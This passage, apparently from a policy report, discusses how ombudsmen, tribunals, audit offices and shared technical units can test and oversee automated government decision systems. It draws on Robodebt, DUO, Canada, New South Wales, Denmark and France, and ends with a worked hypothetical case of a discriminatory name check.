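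In the New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025), the sponsors described an independent office that would "audit, monitor, and regulate" agencies' AI tools and investigate complaints from the public. The bill the council first considered, *Int. No. 199*, gave the office less power. The mayor would appoint the director, and the city's technology department would set up the office in consultation with the commissioner of investigation. The office would assess tools before deployment and report signs of bias to the agency. But it would analyse the data and tools "provided to the office by an agency", and the bill gave it no express power to demand missing material or stop a launch.

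The council amended the bill before the vote, and the accompanying standards may give the office more authority. But if the final law lets agencies decide whether to grant access, the office could have the same trouble as the task force. A director who serves the mayor can probably persuade agencies more easily than a temporary group of volunteers, but only while the mayor wants the answers.

The original definition of an algorithmic tool covered machine learning, predictive analytics and "similar methods of data analysis". It excluded basic computerised processes such as calculators and spreadsheets, unless they materially affected people's rights or benefits. A city lawyer could read a benefit formula as either covered or excluded. The complaints process covered only potentially unlawful discrimination, so someone whose subsidy was wrong because the program used the wrong month's income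 would have to complain elsewhere, even if the office had approved the program.

### Separate reviewers in New South Wales, and disclosure in Britain

New South Wales has both a central technical check and an active ombudsman, and the two don't duplicate each other's work. Since 2022, state agencies have had to assess their AI projects under a common framework. They send riskier projects to an AI Review Committee, which includes experts from outside government. The committee advises the agency, which remains responsible for the project.

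The state Ombudsman can investigate once a system is in use. In 2024, with help from university researchers, the office also mapped automated systems across the public sector and identified 275 in use or development. Its definition covered systems with or without AI, so the map could include rules-based software that the committee would have no reason to see. Including such software matters because the main legal problem with the debt collection program that took money from people's bank accounts was whether a computer could make the decision at all.

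The map relied heavily on what agencies reported about themselves and did not test the systems, but an overseer can use it to choose what to examine. The Ombudsman could compare the 275 systems with the committee's list and look first at those that affect people's income or housing but never received a technical review. For the systems that were reviewed, an investigator could also use the committee's advice to see which weaknesses the agency had known about before launch.

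The British government relies more on disclosure. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central departments to publish records of the algorithmic tools that affect the public. A record describes what the tool does, what data it uses, how officials use the results and what risks the department has identified. The department writes the record itself and can publish it without an independent test.

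Such a record could help someone who did not know that software had played a part in a decision, but it would be less useful to someone who suspected that the software was biased. Britain's audit office found that the Department for Work and Pensions had little ability to test its fraud model for unfairness, so even an accurate record of that model would not show whether it was unfair. Canada's published peer reviews can add a judgement by someone outside the project, though that judgement may also rest on the department's own tests.

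### Early access and the power to stop a launch

A fault is usually easiest to fix before launch. In the rent subsidy example, a reviewer who compared the program with the Act before launch could have had the wrong income period corrected. A year after launch, the agency would have to search 200,000 decisions, pay arrears and perhaps find people who had already lost their homes.

The government also has the most influence over a vendor before it signs the contract. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department that buys proprietary software to make sure the government keeps the right to test it for an audit, investigation or court case, and to authorise outsiders to do so. The 2024 draft kept this requirement. A similar clause would have made it much harder for Houston's school district to dismiss teachers using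 scores that nobody could verify. Such a clause also helps a court or ombudsman years later, even if the first reviewer never used it.

But a reviewer cannot observe how people will use a system before it is in use. A review of DUO's score before launch, for example, could not have shown how staff would choose students for visits. Reviewers can learn more by running a new system alongside officials for a few weeks, without letting its results count, and then investigating the cases where those results differ from the officials' decisions. Even that would not show how officials behave once they can see the system's results.

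Canadian departments must update their assessments on a schedule and when a system's functions or scope change. Requiring an update whenever the relevant law changes would also help, as Australia's unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments showed.

In Canada and the United States, the power to stop a launch, often presented as the main advantage of an early check, belongs to senior officials and, for Canada's Level IV systems, to ministers. The people who examine the system can only advise them. This may work well when the problem is a programming error that everybody wants to fix, but it is less reliable when the problem threatens the programme's purpose or the savings ministers expect from it. In 2014, lawyers in Australia's social services department doubted that calculating debts from averaged income was consistent with the law, but the Robodebt scheme went ahead anyway.

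Such a warning would be harder to ignore if the department published the reviewers' major concerns, and its answer to each, before launch. Canada only encourages departments to publish their responses. It could also have the Treasury Board Secretariat choose the reviewers, so that they did not depend on the project team for work. Someone else could redo the questionnaire for a random sample of Level I systems. If one in five of those turned out to belong at Level II, the secretariat would have good evidence that departments were scoring their own systems too leniently.

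## Whether one body should do both jobs, and how the findings are joined

The people who check a government system before launch usually work for the department that wants to use it, or hope to be hired by that department again. An ombudsman or a court is independent of the department, but rarely employs anyone who can test software. A government could put testers in the ombudsman's office or the tribunals, set up a separate technical regulator, or create one team that serves all the oversight bodies.

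### Testers in the ombudsman's office

An ombudsman can already demand records and question officials, so a data scientist who joined the office could start work without a new Act of parliament. The office also receives the complaints, so if several people describe the same odd refusal, an investigator can ask the data scientist to search the agency's data for others like it.

The BC Ombudsperson's *Getting Ahead of the Curve* (2021), a joint report with Yukon's ombudsman and British Columbia's privacy commissioner, explained how automated systems can obstruct an investigation. Investigators may be unable to retrace a decision because a vendor keeps the software secret or the model is too complex. Without a good audit trail, reconstructing decisions one by one takes too much work. If a company only describes its data instead of handing it over, the company decides what is relevant to the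 investigation. Two years later, Chalke wrote in *Implications and Challenges of AI for Parliamentary Ombuds Work in Canada* that his office can assess only the outputs when it cannot see the inputs or the code.

That is less of a handicap than it sounds. Finding the disparity in DUO's checks on Dutch students did require statisticians, but they found it in outputs that a statistics office had linked to data on the students' origins.

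The Canadian offices wanted every public body to send them a fairness and privacy assessment of each existing or planned AI programme. They also asked for laws that would let ombudsmen and privacy commissioners run joint audits and investigations, partly to share technical expertise, which suggests they did not expect each office to hire enough experts of its own. In Yukon one person already holds both posts, which may suit a small territory. The offices were still pressing for changes to the law in a later joint statement, *B.C. independent oversight offices urge public consultation, legislative reform* (BC's Office of the Human Rights Commissioner).

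Denmark shows how much an ombudsman can achieve by mainly legal means. It has no specialised administrative courts, so the Parliamentary Ombudsman is the main guardian of good administration. *An emerging new sub discipline within Danish Administrative Law* (Motzfeldt, 2024) describes the basic rule that public bodies must design and use IT systems to support compliance with the law, including principles older than computers. For example, Danes may have someone represent them in dealings with an authority, so case law calls for online self-service systems to accept a power of attorney, or for the authority to offer another channel. The ombudsman published an opinion on the design of a file system as early as 2006.

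*Developing Administrative Law into Handling the Challenges of Digital Government in Denmark* describes two duties that grew out of this work. Authorities must build the relevant legal principles into a system's design and must list those principles and the relevant legislation during development. An auditor checking traceability could start from that list. The article also warns that some authorities had already lost track of how their own systems worked.

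In the Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2019* (2020), Niels Fenger, who had just taken office, promised to put a lot of effort into monitoring digital government. He said the office often achieves most through investigations it opens itself, because these can uncover problems that affect many people. But a new ombudsman may not keep a predecessor's priorities, and Denmark has since appointed Christian Britten Lundblad to the post, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *2025 Annual Report available in English*.

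The Danish examples concern faults that a lawyer can see, such as a form with no place for a representative. They do not show that the office could measure whether a learned model is wrong more often about one group than about others.

Putting testers in a tribunal is harder. A tribunal decides disputes between a person and an agency, so it would be unfair for its members to take private advice from their own testers on a disputed point. The testers could instead write a report that both sides can read and challenge, but they would still see only the few cases that people bring.

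### A separate technical regulator

A specialist regulator can test a system that nobody has complained about. It can also offer programmers and statisticians a career among colleagues who understand their work, which may be difficult for an office run by lawyers.

Legal academics at Monash University recommended an AI Safety Commissioner to oversee automated decision-making, according to the university's *Law faculty robodebt submission highlights how to prepare for future automation challenges*. They did not expect the commissioner to replace legal review. Their submission also called for changes to how courts, tribunals and the Ombudsman review decisions, and for a law ensuring that an automated outcome counts as a "decision" that people can challenge. The royal commission mentioned such a commissioner and a stronger Office of the Australian Information Commissioner as candidates for the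 auditing role it had in mind.

The legal scholars Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng go further and propose giving both jobs to one body. As Carney describes it, the body would review individual cases when people applied and high-profile matters automatically, and would continually check that systems were up to date and working as intended. Carney considers this arguably the most effective arrangement suggested so far. He would rather let people take concerns about a system to a broad oversight body than add those concerns to tribunal hearings, which might overload the tribunal.

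Sheehy and Ng borrow the idea of a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. In statistics, a model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the events happen. If it gives each of 1,000 people a 10% chance of having been overpaid, about 100 of them should have been. But a well-calibrated model can still use a characteristic that the law forbids it to use, so a regulator enforcing this right would need lawyers as well as statisticians.

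A body with both jobs might also have to judge its own work. If someone complained about a system it had approved, it would have a reason to defend its approval. The answer is to keep a right of appeal to a tribunal that took no part in the testing.

Ng also contributed to the Monash submission. Ng's earlier call for technical expertise in the Ombudsman's office is compatible with a separate regulator, because an ombudsman who refers a system to that regulator still needs someone who can understand the regulator's answer.

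Australia set up an AI Safety Institute in 2026 to oversee and coordinate the government's adoption of AI, but Carney finds its enforcement powers unclear. Unless it can demand an agency's data and publish what it finds, it cannot do the work the Monash academics wanted a commissioner to do.

### One team for several overseers

In 2020, France created a shared technical service called the Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique (PEReN, the centre of expertise for digital regulation). Its data scientists and engineers analyse data and build tools for other public bodies, including the competition, privacy and media regulators. Those regulators run their own investigations and decide whether somebody has broken the law. Because the regulators share this service, PEReN can apply what it learns on one regulator's case to another's, and no regulator has to recruit a full technical team.

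PEReN is evidence that regulators can share testers, but it mainly serves regulators of online platforms, so it is not evidence that such a team can test a benefits agency. It also works under government ministers, which matters less when it examines a video app than it would if it examined a ministry's fraud model. A unit for government systems should answer to parliament, perhaps as part of the audit office, which already has access to agencies' records.

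### Staff, money and independence

Suppose a country has six overseers: an ombudsman, a tribunal, an audit office, a data protection authority, an equality body and an AI regulator. Testing an automated decision system takes at least a programmer, a statistician and someone who can extract data from old government computers. Giving each overseer all three would take 18 people, and an office would lose a third of its team whenever one member resigned.

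A shared unit of nine could run several tests at once and keep working after a few resignations. Each overseer would still need one person who could write a sensible request and notice a weak answer, bringing the total to 15 people. This would save a modest amount on salaries, but the main benefit is that the country would have at least one team capable of a difficult test.

The drawback of sharing a unit is that an ombudsman with an urgent case may have to wait behind the audit office's annual programme. The unit could reserve time for each overseer and for urgent requests, and publish its queue so that parliament can see whether the unit needs more staff.

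A hostile government can weaken any of these arrangements. Ng warned that Australian governments had cut oversight bodies' budgets, reduced their powers and attacked them personally. The Administrative Review Council, which wrote Australia's 2004 principles on automated decisions, was abolished for a time. A new regulator that deals only with government software may have few defenders, while a government can underfund a technical team inside an ombudsman's office without much publicity. A budget that parliament approves for several years at a time would help in both cases. A shared unit has some extra protection because six institutions would notice if it stopped answering requests.

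### Gaps, duplicated inquiries and false reassurance

A regulator created to oversee AI might have no power to examine a simple formula like the one behind Robodebt. An ombudsman can examine it, but may be unable to demand a vendor's files. A shared unit that worked only on request would do nothing if no overseer had the authority to ask. The law should therefore base the unit's remit on the government decision, whatever technology produces it, and let the unit start some tests without a request.

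Several bodies can also investigate the same system, as happened with Australia's aged care tool. Agencies complain about answering the same questions repeatedly, and the complaint is fair when investigators each request the same data in a different format. But a second legal opinion can be valuable. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 investigation of Robodebt did not address whether the scheme was legal, so it should not have been treated as final. The overseers should share one set of test results and reach their own legal conclusions.

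The most serious objection to separating the work is that people will take a technical pass as proof that a system is lawful. A minister under pressure could say that independent experts had tested the software and found no fault, which might be true even if the program accurately applied an unlawful rule. Giving both jobs to one body does not remove this risk, because that body may announce a single result. Each published result should have separate technical and legal findings. If nobody has examined the law, the legal finding should read "not examined", as it would have in Deloitte's review of the Australian job-seeker system.

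### Carney's objection

Carney doubts that any of this addresses the causes of the harm. He accepts that Australia's reforms protect individuals better than before, but argues that they leave in place the pressures that produced Robodebt. He draws on research that identifies three such pressures: how the government sets its budget, the division between the department that makes welfare policy and the agency that delivers payments, and the system for enforcing welfare rules. Ministers expected departments to find savings. The people who delivered the payments could not change the policy, so they could save money only by running services more cheaply or recovering more from claimants.

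The government expected Robodebt to save $4 billion or more. Carney thinks a government will never publicise a measure of that size before it announces the budget, so a duty to consult the public beforehand would achieve little. He thinks public hearings before an independent body, similar to those for planning permission, would probably work, but that cost, delay and politics rule them out.

This is a strong argument against expecting too much from a technical auditor. A tester can report that a debt scheme will be wrong about 30% of people, and a cabinet that wants the money can still go ahead. But testing can help against budget pressure. If 30% of the debts are wrong, the government cannot lawfully collect that money, and it may also have to pay for repayments and compensation. The finance ministry could refuse to count savings from an automated scheme until an independent test had estimated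 its errors. Carney similarly suggests that a new scheme should start as a trial and that the finance department should accept that the savings may shrink. He also wants a regulator with enforcement powers that looks for harm without waiting for complaints.

### What counts as an error, and how many are too many

The error count depends on how the law is read, so the agency should publish its reading, and the ombudsman or another legal reviewer should be able to dispute it before the count begins. If they cannot agree, a court or tribunal decides.

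In their *Submission* (2022) to the Robodebt royal commission, AUSCL (a society for computers and law) and the UNSW Allens Hub (a university research centre) suggested turning legal duties into technical requirements. For example, the law puts the burden of proof on the agency, so the software should not be able to issue a debt without evidence for every fortnight. They also proposed a "Policy Twin", a public digital model of the welfare and tax rules that anyone could use to test a system's results. If the agency wrote the model, the model could contain the same misreading of the Act as the system, so a lawyer from outside the agency should approve the test cases.

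Legal disagreements can last for years. Services Australia's computers divided people's earnings wrongly when a period of work overlapped two benefit fortnights, but the tribunal and the Federal Court disagreed on the correct method, and the High Court did not settle the matter until 2026. Testers should not wait that long, since they can publish the figure under each method, keep the data and recalculate after the ruling.

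The agency should not set its own tolerable error rate, because it would benefit from a high one. The minister could propose a limit after the technical unit has advised on what a test could detect, and parliament could approve it before launch. Separate limits should apply to different kinds of error and to groups that the law protects.

Any limit below which errors are ignored should apply to a person's total loss, because small errors add up. Carney reports that the earnings mistake caused at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments, many of them small in any one fortnight but large by the end. An error of $4 a fortnight comes to $104 a year and $520 after five years. Across 100,000 people, that would be $52 million, yet a limit that ignored errors below $5 a fortnight would miss it.

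The limit on the error rate determines when the agency has to stop or repair the system. Anyone who received a wrong decision is still entitled to a correction, even if the error rate is only 0.1%.

### Who can demand a test, and what they exchange

Courts, tribunals, ombudsmen, audit offices, data protection authorities and equality bodies should be able to request a test. Members of the public should go through one of these bodies, because a small unit could not handle thousands of direct requests.

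Article 77 of the EU's AI Act requires only that a test take place within a reasonable time. Better rules would give the technical unit ten working days to accept a request or refuse it with reasons, and 90 days to report. The unit could take longer if it published an explanation. The body requesting the test should be able to require the agency to immediately preserve its logs, data and old software.

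The overseer should send the unit the legal question, the groups to compare and a summary of the complaints, usually without names. The unit should return the version it tested, its method, the error rates with their margins of uncertainty, and anything it could not check. The agency also needs the case numbers of the wrong decisions so it can correct them. The unit, not the agency or its vendor, should choose which data to examine.

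Source code and personal data can stay with the unit. The BC Ombudsperson suggested that secret systems be reviewed behind closed doors by people with the authority to assess them and a legal duty to protect the material. In a court case, the other side's expert should be able to inspect the code on the same terms. The error rates and the method should be public, because people cannot dispute a result they cannot see.

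Many ombudsmen must investigate in private, and a court may be unable to use their files. The technical unit should therefore write its report as a separate document, and its staff should be available to answer questions in court.

### Stopping a system and reopening its decisions

The head of an agency can usually suspend a system, and a court can order its suspension, but an ombudsman can only recommend it. The technical unit should not have the power to suspend a system either, because switching off a payment system may hurt more people than the fault does, and weighing those harms is not a technical judgment.

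The unit could instead issue a warning when its results exceed the limit. The agency would have five working days to suspend the faulty part or publish its reasons for continuing. If the reasons were poor, the ombudsman or equality body could ask a court for an urgent order, though some countries would first have to give them the right to do so.

The law should also let the agency correct every affected decision without waiting for people to apply, and pause appeal deadlines during a test. If the agency cannot separate the good decisions from the bad, it may have to reverse them all, as the Dutch government did with DUO's penalties. Parliament can also change the law retrospectively. Australia's did so over the misallocated earnings, with a compensation scheme that Carney calls arbitrary. Retrospective legislation can end the uncertainty quickly, but it lets the government decide how much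 compensation to pay for its own mistake.

### A hypothetical case, from complaint to correction

This hypothetical case assumes a shared technical unit and the rules above. An agency pays a benefit to 300,000 people, 30,000 of whom were born abroad. Once a year, its system compares each person's name with the population register and stops the payment if the spellings differ. Officials have often spelled the same foreign name in different ways. Parliament allows the check to wrongly stop payments to at most 2% of all recipients and at most 3% of any large group.

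| Day | Responsible body | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ombudsman | Receives a complaint from a woman whose payment has stopped, and tells her how to ask the tribunal for an urgent hearing |
| 10 | Ombudsman | Finds 14 similar complaints and requires the agency to preserve its records and software |
| 20 | Ombudsman and equality body | Jointly ask for a test of how often the check stops payments to the right person, by place of birth |
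| 30 | Technical unit | Accepts the request and publishes its test plan |
| 60 | Technical unit | Warns the agency that early results exceed the limit for people born abroad |
| 67 | Head of the agency | Suspends the name check and resumes the stopped payments while officials look into them |
| 120 | Technical unit | Publishes the full results |
| 150 | Tribunal | Decides the woman's case and rules on what the Act requires |
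| 165 | Equality body | Finds that the check discriminated indirectly against people born abroad |
| 240 | Agency | Finishes reviewing every stopped payment and pays what it owes |
| 300 | Technical unit and ombudsman | Retest the repaired check and examine a sample of the corrections |
| Following year | Audit office | Reports to parliament on the cost and on anyone the agency missed |

The agency's records show that the check stopped 4,700 payments in the past year, 2,000 of them to people born abroad. The unit draws 400 stopped payments at random from that group and 400 from the rest, and has independent officials establish who the recipients are. The recipient was the right person in 360 of the 400 cases involving people born abroad and in 200 of the other 400.

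| Group | Recipients | Payments stopped | Share wrongly stopped in the sample | Estimated wrongful stops | Share of all recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | 30,000 | 2,000 | 90% | 1,800 | 6% |
| Others | 270,000 | 2,700 | 50% | 1,350 | 0.5% |
| Total | 300,000 | 4,700 | About 67% | 3,150 | 1.05% |

The check's overall rate is well within the 2% limit, but the rate for people born abroad is twice that limit. The check would have passed a test that reported only the total.

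The agency argues that there were no errors. The Act allows it to stop a payment when it cannot confirm someone's identity, and it reads a different spelling as a failure to confirm. The unit cannot settle that argument, so it reports 3,150 wrongful stops on the ombudsman's reading and none on the agency's. The tribunal then rules that the agency must consider other evidence, such as a date of birth and an identity number, before it stops a payment. The equality body relies on the same test results, and on the fact that checking this other evidence would have caught impostors with far less harm to people born abroad.

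To identify the people counted in the estimate, the agency has to review all 4,700 cases. A corrected program, which accepts known variations in spelling if the other details match, clears 2,600 of them. Officials examine the remaining 2,100. At half an hour each, that takes 1,050 hours, or about six weeks for five people.

The agency pays the arrears without asking anyone to apply. Some people will have moved or closed their bank accounts after their payments stopped, so the agency gives the ombudsman a list of those it cannot find and keeps their money available.
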